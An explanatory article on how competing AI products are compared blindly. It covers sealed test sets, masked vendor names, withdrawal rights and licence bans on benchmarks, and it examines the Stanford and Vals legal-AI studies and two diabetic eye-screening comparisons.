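# Blind comparative testing of competing AI products: confidentiality, common methods and the right to withdraw

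## Why competing AI products are hard to test side by side

Comparative testing of AI products means giving several companies' systems the same work and reporting how well each one did. Hospitals, law firms and public agencies use such comparisons to choose between products whose makers all advertise good results. The makers' figures can be unreliable. NHS England reviewed independent evaluations of 13 medical AI technologies and reports that some evaluators found accuracy results different from the company's own.

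Independent comparisons usually go better with the companies' help, but companies have reasons to withhold it. Evaluators may therefore offer to hide who made which product, keep scores private until they are final, or let a company withdraw before publication. These terms make companies easier to recruit, but they also change what the published result means.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a university institute wants to know which AI product best answers questions about commercial leases. It invites four companies. Arden, Brill and Corvo accept, and each is a *vendor*, a company whose AI product the institute tests. Dunmore declines before any testing takes place, which is a *refusal*. The institute is a *neutral evaluator* because it runs the comparison and sells no competing product.

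The institute writes 200 questions that no vendor sees before or during the test (a *sealed test set*). Property lawyers grade the answers without knowing which vendor's product produced them (*blind scoring*). Under the agreement, the report will use a letter in place of each vendor's name (*masked results*), and any vendor may remove its product or its results before publication (the *right to withdraw*).

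Arden scores 81 percent, Brill 74 and Corvo 58, and Corvo then withdraws. If the institute discloses the withdrawal, it is a *recorded exit*. If the report covers only Arden and Brill and there is no public trace of a third product, it is a *silent exit*, and outsiders cannot tell Corvo from Dunmore or from a company that never heard of the test.

Arden entered five versions of its product, and the institute published only the highest score, 81. This is called *best-of-N selection*. On 200 questions, chance alone can easily move a product's score by three points in either direction, so Arden's five entries gave it more chances at a lucky score than Brill's single entry. Arden's best version may still be better than Brill's.

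The reader sees a score of 81 for Vendor A and 74 for Vendor B. A law firm that relies on these scores could make a serious mistake even though both are correct.

### What each side stands to lose

Corvo's worry is the easiest to understand, since every rival's sales team can quote a last place in a neutral ranking. Taking part can also expose a company's technology, because a thorough evaluator may ask for an unreleased version or for details of how the system works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced AI models, warns that outsiders cannot always repeat a company's tests because some techniques rely on sensitive intellectual property. The Forum represents the companies under test, but the concern is real.

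Results can also be out of date by the time they are published. NHS England advises allowing at least two years for an evaluation that covers several hospital sites, and vendors keep improving their products during that time. A vendor that fixes a fault in March can fairly object if a report in June still describes it. Only two of NHS England's 13 evaluations used randomised trials. Most of the others compared a site before and after it adopted the product, partly because that design can accommodate software updates.

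The institute also faces risks. If the questions leak, a vendor can tune its product to them, and the lawyers must write a new set before anyone can run the test again. A vendor that dislikes the result can close the institute's account or sue. Even the threat of a lawsuit may harm a small non-profit almost as much as a lawsuit would.

Buyers usually have no part in negotiating these terms. A law firm considering Corvo's product finds no warning in the institute's report, and Corvo's withdrawal has raised the published average from 71 to 77.5 even though no product has improved.

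### Four meanings of "blind"

People call a comparison "blind" when someone involved does not know something, but who that is and what they do not know vary widely. The institute could run its lease test in any of the following ways, each with only one kind of blindness.

| Who is blind | To what | A test with this kind alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Which vendor produced an answer | The lawyers grade unlabelled answers. The questions have been public for a year, the vendors follow one another's scores, and the report names everyone. |
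| Vendors | The questions | The institute seals the questions. The lawyers see each product's logo as they grade, the vendors follow one another's scores, and the report names everyone. |
| Vendors | Who their rivals are, or how they scored | The institute deals with each vendor separately until publication. The questions are public, the lawyers see the logos, and the report names everyone. |
| Readers | The vendors' names | The report prints letters. The vendors know the questions and one another's scores, and the lawyers see the logos. |

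Unlabelled answers protect against a judge who admires Brill, and sealed questions keep vendors from rehearsing, but neither measure solves the other problem. If Corvo cannot see its rivals' scores, it has to decide whether to withdraw knowing only that it scored 58 percent, which could be first place or last.

Hiding vendors' names in the results, unlike other forms of confidentiality, does not make the scores more accurate. It protects the vendors' reputations, but it also keeps buyers from learning which product to buy. Even that protection can be weak in a small market. If only three companies sell software for commercial leases, people in the trade will probably guess who Vendor B is.

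### A common method

A test can be blind in all four ways and still be unfair. A fair test also needs a *common method*: the same tasks, kind of access, settings and scoring rule for every product. If the institute tests Arden's paid professional edition against Brill's free demonstration, it mostly compares two price tiers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt, and that results can also shift with the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The Forum adds that evaluators of the most advanced models have no shared technical standards, so their results are hard to compare.

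Giving each product the same tasks is the hardest condition to meet, because products have different purposes. This led to a dispute in 2024 over a Stanford University study of how often AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters "hallucinate", meaning that they make a false statement or wrongly claim that a source supports a statement. The researchers tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI on research into primary law (statutes and court decisions), but the tool draws only on a library of how-to guides, templates and checklists. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* objected that the company had designed the tool to decline questions unrelated to that library, so a poor result was no surprise.

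The objection is valid but incomplete. If Corvo's product drafts leases and the institute asks it to find case law, a low score reflects the mismatch and is little evidence of how well the product drafts. *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), from the legal technology site LawNext, reports that the researchers said Thomson Reuters had denied them access several times to the better-suited product, AI-Assisted Research in Westlaw Precision. Thomson Reuters says it recommended that product and provided access after the researchers offered it an advance look, days before publication. Both accounts can be true, which puts any evaluator in an awkward position, because a vendor can withhold the right product and then correctly object that the evaluator tested the wrong one.

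The researchers ran the study again with the Westlaw product included. The published version, *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025), reports that this product answered accurately 42 percent of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools in the test. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions, the highest rate of any system. Which of the two did better depends on whether the scoring rule counts accurate answers, which favours Westlaw, or penalises only false statements, which favours Ask Practical Law AI.

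It therefore matters who writes the scoring rule. In a statement printed in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters asked researchers to use products for their intended purpose and to establish benchmarks and definitions in partnership with people working in the industry. The first request is reasonable, but the second would give vendors a say in the scoring, and every vendor has a rule it prefers. NHS England more modestly advises evaluators to establish a product's intended purpose at the outset, find out about any plans to change it, and get an early written agreement on who does what and who shares which data.

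### When a vendor can leave

A written agreement can also specify when a vendor may withdraw. The four natural points to withdraw differ in what the vendor knows by then.

When Corvo is invited to a comparative test, it can judge its chances only from its own private testing. It may refuse because those results give it good reason to fear losing, or equally because its engineers are busy, and outsiders have little basis for telling which.

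Once Corvo has seen the method, it knows whether the tasks suit its product. This is the best time to object about intended use, because the institute can still change the tasks or test a different product. A vendor that withdraws at this stage does so before seeing any scores.

Once Corvo has seen its score, it can decide whether to withdraw based on the result. It may still have good reasons to withdraw (the institute may have tested an old version or misconfigured the software), but a retest or a printed reply would deal with most of those. Withdrawals made after companies have seen their scores will tend to remove low scores.

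After seeing the draft report, Corvo also knows how the institute describes its failures and, unless the draft leaves out the rivals' results, where it ranks. Even a vendor with a respectable score may then prefer to withdraw if a competitor scored higher.

Readers therefore lose more information the later a silent exit happens. A recorded exit can be more or less detailed. The institute could write that Corvo withdrew after seeing its score, or only that one of three vendors withdrew. The second version is compatible with masked results and still lets readers know that the table is incomplete.

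### Why evaluators ask permission

The institute could have bought three subscriptions, run its questions and published the scores without negotiating, as some evaluators do. Others seek the vendors' consent, as in the 2025 Vals reports on legal AI products. With consent, evaluators can get the right product, the right settings and someone to call when the software breaks. Consent also lets them publish the results, which some software licences otherwise forbid.

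Such a term is often called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin. In 1982 he and his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill developed the Wisconsin Benchmark, tested several databases with it and published the results, which showed that Oracle's was very slow. Twenty years later, DeWitt told Dyck (2002, *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*) that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, had phoned the department's chair and demanded that the university fire him, but the university declined. "Everybody soon inserted this clause," DeWitt recalled, except IBM. His account is good evidence for the quarrel and for how far the clause spread, but weaker evidence for who wrote the first one. Olsson and Xin (2021), in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, credit Oracle, but they were writing for Databricks, another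 database vendor, and cite Wikipedia for the clause's origin.

They also describe how the clause affected research. Papers began comparing anonymous systems under names like "DBMS-X", and many benchmarks were never published. The anonymous results were masked too, but because of licence terms rather than an agreement with an evaluator.

Oracle's *General Terms*, in a version for Romania dated July 2024, still bar customers from disclosing benchmark results without written consent. AI companies have adopted the clause as well. The *Master Services Agreement* of Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, was updated in June 2026. It forbids customers to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information" and lets the company suspend an account over material violations. A February 2025 NVIDIA licence for evaluating pre-release software and models classes benchmark results as confidential and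 requires written consent to disclose them. However, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they affect academic research and found substantial variation.

Other vendors, by contrast, allow comparative testing under certain conditions. In 2021 Databricks replaced its clause restricting benchmarks with a reciprocal one, under which a competitor that benchmarks Databricks loses the right to forbid Databricks from benchmarking its products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has similar terms, updated in May 2026. Customers may test its services and publish the results if they disclose everything needed to replicate the test and accept that AWS may test their products in return. *Transparency in benchmarking* (Dicken) announces nearly the same wording for the database company PlanetScale. The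 reciprocal condition matters little to a neutral evaluator, which has no competing product. The replication condition is more of a problem because, read literally, it would oblige the institute to hand over its sealed questions. Neither Databricks nor AWS extends the permission to beta products, so these terms don't cover tests of the newest versions.

A court might not enforce a licence's ban on publishing test results. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewall products, including one from Network Associates, the company behind McAfee software. The magazine had apparently asked the company for permission and been refused. After a poor review, the company protested and quoted its clause against publishing reviews. New York's attorney general sued and won an injunction in January 2003. FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates,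 Inc* records that the clause appeared under the heading "rules and regulations" and was missing from the licence agreement, so buyers could think that some outside law forbade reviews. The injunction rested only on that wording, which the judge found deceptive, and the ruling did not decide whether a plainly written contract term would stand.

In CRN's *Judge*, a trade-press report on the case, the company's president is quoted as saying that the clause was there to make sure reviewers used the latest version. The replacement text asks testers to check with the company first that they have the current product, which meets the same concern without a ban. At the time, Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* called such clauses a major impediment to database research and expressed hope that the ruling might loosen them, but Oracle's clause was still in place two decades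 later.

For evaluators of AI products, account suspension may be a greater danger than a lawsuit. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a legal paper, observes that users regularly break AI companies' broad terms of use, and the enforcement it describes consists mostly of account suspensions. Most AI products run on the vendor's own computers, so a vendor can stop a test halfway through by suspending the evaluator's account. The vendor has then in effect withdrawn at a time of its choosing, with no agreement about what the evaluator may publish.

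## Legal AI products: the Vals reports of 2025

The Stanford researchers who tested legal research tools in 2024 had no agreement with the companies that made them. LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers never contacted his company. The company's terms of service prohibited automated access, so the researchers pasted each question into a chat window by hand. The dispute over their results helped shape two reports that Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published in 2025 with the vendors' consent.

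### The Stanford study and its critics

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the study, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the products had failed. Some came from the bar exam, some concerned recent changes in the law, and some contained a false premise. Graders with legal training scored every answer. Another grader, who had not taken part in the first round or seen its grades, then scored a sample of 48 answers and agreed 85.4 percent of the time. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 percent. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw product hallucinated on 33 percent.

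Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, gave a very different figure in a reply the company published. He said the product was about 90 percent accurate in internal tests "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford study included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

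The 42 and 90 percent figures could both be right. The first comes from questions that the researchers chose to be hard, and the second from something like the everyday mix. The Stanford paper accepts that its hallucination rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. It adds that only the vendors know what ordinary use looks like. That is a fair complaint, because it means outsiders can't check Dahn's mix of questions.

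LexisNexis objected to the timing of the tests. The researchers ran their questions on Lexis+ AI between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and the company released a new version in late April. Pfeifer said that it addressed many of the problems. He was right about the dates, and the researchers acknowledge that their results do not cover the newer version. The results therefore do not show whether it performed any better.

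Vals was already planning its own study, in which it would get each vendor's permission and technical help, take its questions from law firms, and have human lawyers do the same work for comparison. Its co-founder Rayan Krishnan told Legal IT Insider that the Stanford results had left many law firms confused and had made Vals "double down" (*Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*). Legaltech Hub, a market analysis company, helped to design the study. Nikki Shaver, who runs the company, says in its *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* that vendors were keen to take part because greater transparency would benefit them as well as buyers. But Krishnan told Artificial Lawyer that getting everyone on board had been like a "diplomatic mission" (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*).

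### The February 2025 study

Vals AI began by asking eight law firms, four of them anonymous, which tasks they wanted tested. The firms then supplied more than 500 sample questions, with documents, model answers and criteria for judging a response. The published report covers seven tasks and uses 240 of these questions. Legal research was also on the original list, but Vals left it for a separate study.

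For the human comparison, the legal services company Cognia Law recruited independent lawyers and gave them the same questions and instructions as the AI products, with two weeks to reply. The assignments looked like ordinary client work, and the lawyers did not know that they were part of a benchmark. This kept them from treating the work as an exam, but they also wrote briefly, as they would for a client, and the scoring penalised omissions. Asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, the lawyers correctly answered that it could, but left out that in some circumstances the other side first had time to fix the problem. All the AI products mentioned this.

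A language model graded the answers. For each check, Vals gave the model a reference answer, one element that a correct response should contain, and guidance on how to judge it. The model returned a pass or a fail with an explanation. On most tasks, a product's score is the percentage of checks it passed. The 30 questions about documents, for example, had 77 checks in total. Vals estimates that grading by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours. It gave only failing scores a second review, so the review would not catch a bad answer marked right.

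The table shows the results in percent. A dash means the vendor did not enter the task. Redlining means proposing or reviewing changes to a contract, and EDGAR is the US securities regulator's database of company filings.

| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | Vincent AI (vLex) | Harvey Assistant (Harvey) | Oliver (Vecflow) | Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 71.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 64.0 | withdrew |
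| Document questions | 70.1 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 94.8 | 74.0 | withdrew |
| Summarisation | 50.3 | 77.2 | 58.9 | 72.1 | 62.4 | withdrew |
| Redlining | 79.7 | – | 53.6 | 59.4 | – | – |
| Transcript analysis | 53.7 | – | 64.8 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Chronologies | 80.2 | 78.0 | withdrew | 80.2 | 66.9 | – |
| EDGAR research | 70.1 | – | – | withdrew | 55.2 | – |

Harvey had the best AI score on five tasks, but some of its leads are small. The margins of error that Vals prints match one standard error, about half the usual 95 percent margin, so Harvey's lead of 5.2 points over CoCounsel on document questions could easily be chance. Harvey's redlining score is also uncertain, because Vals gives it as 65.0 in its summary table and 59.4 in its discussion of the task. There were 69 checks, so 59.4 percent is 41 passes, while 65.0 percent matches no whole number of passes. With either score, Harvey finished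 ahead of vLex and behind the lawyers.

### Who left the February study

Vals let each vendor withdraw its product from a single task or from the whole study at any time before publication. According to Legal IT Insider, vendors could withdraw even after seeing the results, but the withdrawal would be made public.

LexisNexis used its right to withdraw. It had entered Lexis+ AI for data extraction, document questions and summarisation, but withdrew from all three after the report was written, staying in only for the upcoming legal research study. The withdrawal was unlikely to go unnoticed, because the study's original announcement, carried by the conference organiser LegalTechTalk, had named LexisNexis as a participant, and Vals recorded the withdrawal in its report. Even Law360, which LexisNexis owns, covered it in *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Legal IT Insider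 predicted that people would read the move, "rightly or wrongly", as a damning verdict on the product's results. LexisNexis kept its scores private, but withdrawing did some harm to its reputation.

The two smaller withdrawals, Harvey's from the EDGAR task and vLex's from the chronologies, got much less attention. Vals marks both in a table of which companies entered which tasks, but writes in its executive summary that Harvey "opted into six out of seven tasks", when Harvey had opted into all seven and withdrawn from one. Law360 wrote that Harvey "stayed out of" EDGAR research, and Legal IT Insider wrote that it had opted into everything else, so both made the withdrawal look like a refusal to enter.

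Harvey may have had good reason to withdraw. Most of the EDGAR questions did not specify a type of filing, and Vals had no way to apply the search filters that some products rely on. The lawyers could use Google and the regulator's search page. Vals admits that the questions did not suit the products. It also found that its citation check had failed an "inordinate number" of answers, partly because the same filing can appear at several web addresses, and it eventually scored citations separately.

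After Harvey withdrew, Vecflow's Oliver was the only AI product left on the task, and it scored 15 points below the lawyers. Vals still calls Oliver the best-performing AI tool there, which Legal Tech Monitor's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) says "would seem a given". Vals also treats Vecflow's decision to stay as a sign that Oliver's design, in which several AI agents divide up the work, matters for this kind of research. That inference is weak, because staying in after a rival leaves is better evidence of a company's willingness to risk a poor result than of its software's quality.

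### Was the LexisNexis result out of date?

LexisNexis told both Legal IT Insider and Artificial Lawyer that the timing "didn't work" because it had upgraded Lexis+ AI with an assistant called Protégé. It said the upgrade had "rendered the benchmarking analysis out-of-date and inaccurate".

LexisNexis (2025) announced that the upgrade, Protégé, was generally available in the United States on 27 January 2025, exactly a month before Vals published its report. Vals had to collect the answers, grade them and write the report, so it very probably tested an earlier version. A law firm that bought Lexis+ AI in March would therefore have bought a different version from the one tested.

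The rest of the explanation is weaker. "Out-of-date" may be fair, but "inaccurate" does not follow, because an accurate score for an old version remains accurate for that version. LexisNexis also had plenty of warning, as Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis formally launches Protégé AI assistant and Create+ AI drafting solution* reports that Protégé had been in beta since August 2024, two months before Vals announced the study. If the timing did not work, LexisNexis could have declined the invitation or withdrawn before the report was finished.

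LexisNexis stayed in for legal research, even though the upgrade affected that too. This could still fit with its concern about testing an old version, because Vals was still collecting the research questions in May 2025 and the later study could have tested the new one. But when Vals collected the research answers in July, more than five months after the launch of Protégé, LexisNexis did not take part. This suggests that the old version was not the company's only concern.

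None of this shows that Lexis+ AI did badly in February. A middling score might have been enough to make a market leader withdraw. Running the same questions on the upgraded product would have tested the explanation much better than comparing dates does.

### The October 2025 study

After the first report, some vendors complained that they had not known about the study. In May the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi reported that Vals had issued an open call for its study of legal research. Any vendor whose customers already used its product for US legal research was eligible. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, released on 16 October 2025, covers three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

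Law firms again supplied the questions, 200 this time, and no vendor received a copy. The questions therefore stayed secret at least until July, when Vals began sending them to the products. It submitted each one at least three times. Magesh and colleagues had pointed out that any such arrangement has a weakness, because testers can only test a closed legal product by sending the questions to the company that runs it.

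Lawyers and law librarians replaced the automated grader. Before they saw an answer, Vals removed details that could identify the product, such as links to a vendor's own database, but kept links to public sources. At least two people scored each answer, and Vals averaged their scores. A third person checked any score of zero. Graders could award up to three points for accuracy, three for authoritativeness (whether the answer cited relevant and valid law) and two for appropriateness (whether a lawyer could pass it on to a client unchanged). These criteria counted for 50, 40 and 10 percent of the total. An accurate, well-presented answer with somewhat weak citations might get three, two and two points, for a total of 50 + 26.7 + 10, or 86.7 percent.

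The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. Counsel Stack came first by a small margin. ChatGPT scored 80 percent on accuracy, the same as the average of the three specialist products. The specialist products averaged six points more than ChatGPT on citations. Citations count for 40 percent of the total score, so this difference adds 2.4 points, which is probably most of the specialist products' overall lead over ChatGPT. Many lawyers would defend the weighting, since a legal answer without a source is of limited use. Still, these results give a buyer who cares mainly about accuracy little reason to prefer a specialist product to ChatGPT.

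The study also shows how much an evaluator depends on vendors even when they have agreed to take part. Vals discovered that two questions specified the wrong jurisdiction for the legal search. It corrected one and collected new answers. It found the other error at the end of the grading, after the vendors had revoked its access, so it dropped the question. Three of the four AI products and the lawyers had identified the mistake and answered correctly.

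Human graders are slower than software, and about three months passed between the last answers and publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* expected vendors to object to the delay. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) thought the objection would be fair, but pointed out that the delay affected all the other vendors too. The day after the report appeared, LexisNexis (2025) announced another addition to Lexis+ AI, access to general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When upgrades come this often, a vendor that considers an outdated test version sufficient reason to withdraw will always have a reason. Vals does at least give the dates on which it collected the answers, so readers can judge how much the results have aged.

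### The missing vendors

Three of the biggest names in legal research are absent from the October report. Vals explains in one sentence that some vendors had opted into legal research as part of the first study, but that after it became a separate study "they chose not to be included". Vals does not name these vendors or give their number, and the wording fits equally well whether a company declined at the outset or left after seeing its score.

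Spokespeople for Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told Legal Tech Monitor that the companies had not opted in, but gave no reason (*Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). vLex agreed to enter Vincent AI but withdrew before the final results came out. Artificial Lawyer reported, without naming the company, that at least one "big player" had taken part and then decided that it did not want its results shown. This may have been vLex or a second company that withdrew.

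A vLex spokesperson said that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. The objection has some merit, because Vals asked each question in isolation, answered no follow-up questions and used none of the products' built-in workflows, all of which it lists as limitations of the study. However, vLex had accepted a similar format in February, when Vals collected plain text answers to set questions and vLex stayed in for five tasks. Artificial Lawyer suggests a simpler explanation, that the big brands were absent because they have more to lose from a comparison, even if they fall short by only one percent.

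The October report does not tell readers that vLex had withdrawn, though this was known in the legal technology trade. Readers could also have worked out part of the story by comparing it with Vals's February report, which lists legal research among the tasks vLex had entered and records that LexisNexis was staying in for it. Legaltech Hub had said in February that the research report would include the same vendors as the first one, plus Lexis+ AI. None of those five companies appears in the October report.

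But the public learned about vLex's exit only because a reporter asked and the company answered. If Artificial Lawyer's "big player" was another company, that company's exit is still not public.

Vals handled these departures differently from those in February, when, according to Legal IT Insider, vendors had agreed that withdrawals would be made public. In October, Vals described the right to withdraw in much the same words but named no one who had used it. It may have changed the terms, or it may have decided that vendors that signed up for the first study had no obligation to take part in the second.

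Vals also changed the principles it set out for its studies. In February the third principle was that the participants should be sufficiently representative of the products that law firms wanted to adopt. In October it was that vendors should remain blind throughout, so that they could not tune their products to the questions. Vals still describes the October participants as "suitably representative", which is hard to accept for a study of legal research that did not include Westlaw, Lexis+ AI or Vincent AI. Counsel Stack came first among four products, and most lawyers probably do their research with something else.

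Vendors on both sides have used the reports in their marketing. Alexi presented its participation as a sign of transparency, "particularly when some competitors opted out". Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* recommends independent benchmarking to law firms and cites CoCounsel's part in the February study. The company is entitled to do so, but it chose to skip the next study. A vendor that can choose its tests one at a time can build a record of only good results.

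### Vals and its customers

Vals discloses in both reports that it has a "customer relationship" with one or more of the participants, but does not say which ones or how much money is involved. Vals sells no competing legal product, so it counts as a neutral evaluator, but readers cannot tell whether the top-ranked company in a table is also paying Vals.

This matters more for the February report, because Vals's own software graded the answers and the report includes a page of praise for each vendor, with advice such as "Firms and institutions will see value in adopting Harvey." In October, outside lawyers and librarians graded anonymised answers, so Vals had less opportunity to favour a customer. There is no sign that it did so in either study, but naming the customers would have let readers judge the conflict of interest themselves.

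Magesh and colleagues argued that credible benchmarks need professional organisations or other third parties with no incentive to compromise the result, and that legal AI had no such institution yet. Vals partly fills that gap, but it needs the vendors' permission for every study, and some of the vendors are its customers.

### After 2025

Vals planned to repeat the study every year, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a new edition of the vendor comparison or any revised exit terms. Its recent legal work has concentrated on general-purpose models. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, updated on 1 October 2026, compares 149 models on publicly available legal reasoning tasks, and the top three are within 0.3 points of one another. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported on a Vals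 evaluation of how well 23 models serve as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. The models were worse at referring people to local services than at explaining the law. Neither evaluation would help a law firm choose between legal products such as Lexis+ AI and CoCounsel.

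## Diabetic eye screening: vendors hidden in one study, named in the next

Vals AI printed vendors' names beside their scores and let vendors withdraw. Researchers comparing AI products for diabetic eye screening have tried two other arrangements. In 2021 a US team published all the scores but did not disclose which company had earned which score. In 2025 an English team published every participant's scores by name. Aaron Lee of the University of Washington led the US study and co-wrote the English one.

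Both teams tested software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the retina, at the back of the eye. The disease often causes no symptoms until a late stage, when it is harder to treat (Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, 2023). Screening programmes therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Trained graders examine the photographs and pick out patients with *referable* disease, meaning damage that a specialist should see. England alone produces more than 12 million such images a year (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, 2025), and up to three people grade each patient's set. Software that could reliably set aside the healthy eyes would spare graders much of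 this work.

### The US study of 2021

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans, taken between 2006 and 2018 at Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta. Each company sent a workstation with its software installed and locked. The software ran without an internet connection or access to the human grades, and had to handle every image, including blurred ones. Companies could ask beforehand about the cameras and image format and adjust their software to suit.

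Sensitivity, the share of people with referable disease whom the software flags, ranged from 51.0 to 85.9 percent. Specificity, the share of people without referable disease whom it clears, ranged from 60.4 to 83.7 percent.

Those figures treat the VA's original grades as correct. Because graders make mistakes, the team also had three eye specialists regrade 735 screening visits without seeing the original grades or each other's. By this stricter standard, algorithm G did about as well as the VA's own graders on both measures. Algorithms E and F caught more disease than the graders but raised more false alarms. Algorithm A missed 25.58 percent of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. That percentage and the paper's significance test are consistent with 11 missed cases out of 43, a small sample, but the VA's graders had caught all of them. Lee and colleagues warned that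 such software would be a serious hazard to patients. All seven algorithms already had regulatory approval or were in use in clinics somewhere.

The paper does not reveal who made algorithm A. To encourage companies to take part, the team had agreed before the study to replace their names with letters. According to Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, the vendors had asked for this. Face recognition testers have used aliases in much the same way.

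Lee and colleagues withheld only which letter stood for which company. They list all 23 companies they invited and name the five that completed the study: Airdoc, Eyenuk, OphtAI, Retina-AI Health and Retmarker. Readers of the US paper therefore know which companies stayed away, unlike readers of Vals's October report.

### What a buyer could do with lettered results

A hospital that read the paper in 2021 learned that regulatory approval and use in other clinics did not guarantee good results on its own patients. Lee called the inconsistency "alarming" in the University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*, which advises any practice that wants such software to test it first. The advice is sound, but a small practice is unlikely to have thousands of images graded by experts to test it with.

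The hospital could not use the paper to buy algorithm G or avoid algorithm A, because the vendors were not named. Lee and colleagues did estimate a break-even price for the three best algorithms: between $15.14 and $18.06 per screening visit for the VA, if the software replaced ophthalmologists' time.

One of the seven algorithms had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An article in Retina Today by members of the US team lists only two approved products, Eyenuk's EyeArt and IDx-DR. The maker of IDx-DR was not among the five participants, so the approved algorithm was almost certainly EyeArt, but the paper does not give its letter, which could be any from A to G. At least one of the five companies must have entered more than one algorithm, but readers cannot tell which letters belong to the same company.

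The masking also did some harm to the better vendors. Anyone who knew the five names could suspect any of them of selling algorithm A, and the maker of algorithm G could not cite a published table that listed it by name at the top.

### How the English study worked

The English team planned from the start to publish the vendors' names, which was not new for the NHS. An earlier study had compared three products. NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, identifies them in *Clinical and technical evidence* as EyeArt, iGradingM and Retmarker. Retina Today reports that one of the three classified every patient's images as diseased or ungradable, so it missed no disease but also cleared no patients. EyeArt and Retmarker were both included in the new study.

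Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*. The team sent the same emails to every vendor. It also circulated all the vendors' questions and the answers, without saying who had asked, so that no vendor got private advice.

Enrolled vendors signed a non-disclosure agreement and received an encrypted set of 6,268 trial images from 1,000 old screening visits. They could use the images only to check that their software worked and had to delete them at the end. The set contained no human grades, and none of its patients appeared in the main test. A vendor could have paid its own doctors to grade the images and used those grades to tune its product, but that would have broken the agreement.

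Each vendor then packed its software into a Docker container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The researchers installed the containers on a secure server at Homerton Healthcare, the NHS trust that runs screening in north-east London. They also signed a non-disclosure agreement with any vendor that wanted its software kept confidential, but vendors could not hide their results.

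A consistency check preceded the main test. The vendor ran the trial images on its own computers, the researchers ran them on the NHS server, and the two sides compared outputs. If the outputs differed, the vendor fixed its software and tried again. The main run began only after the vendor had confirmed that the installation was correct. Getting this confirmation before the vendor has a score addresses one of the most common objections to a bad score, that the evaluator set the product up wrongly.

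The researchers then ran each product on 1.2 million images from 202,886 consecutive screening visits in 2021 and 2022. No vendor had used this programme's images to develop its software. The researchers stored the human grades separately and matched them to the software's answers only afterwards. In effect, this was a sealed test set, with the added protection that the images never left the NHS server.

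Vendors took 48 to 269 days to deliver their software, and fixing faults on the trial images took another 101 days on average. Several had built their products to run in the cloud and struggled to make them work offline. The main run took 105 days for the slowest product, until the researchers cut this to 15 by splitting the job into parallel batches. A vendor with few engineers might well decline such an invitation even if it had nothing to hide.

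The researchers declare no conflict of interest involving any of the vendors. One vendor, NEC Software Solutions, makes the database in which the screening programme stores its images and grades. Rudnicka and colleagues name the supplier in their methods, and nothing suggests that this connection helped its product.

### What the named results look like

Eight vendors took part, and every one that enrolled appears in the results. The table gives their main scores in percent.

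| Vendor and product | Sensitivity for referable disease | False positives, no visible retinopathy | False positives, everyone without referable disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC Software Solutions, NEC | 98.7 | 61.4 | 69.5 |
| Eyenuk, EyeArt | 98.2 | 26.4 | 39.8 |
| EyeCheckup, Eyecheckup AI | 95.8 | 50.6 | 60.1 |
| Evolucare, OphtAI | 89.8 | 13.2 | 25.5 |
| Artelus, DRISTi | 87.2 | 38.9 | 44.0 |
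| Remidio, Remidio | 87.0 | 8.6 | 19.1 |
| MONA.health, MONA | 84.2 | 4.3 | 13.5 |
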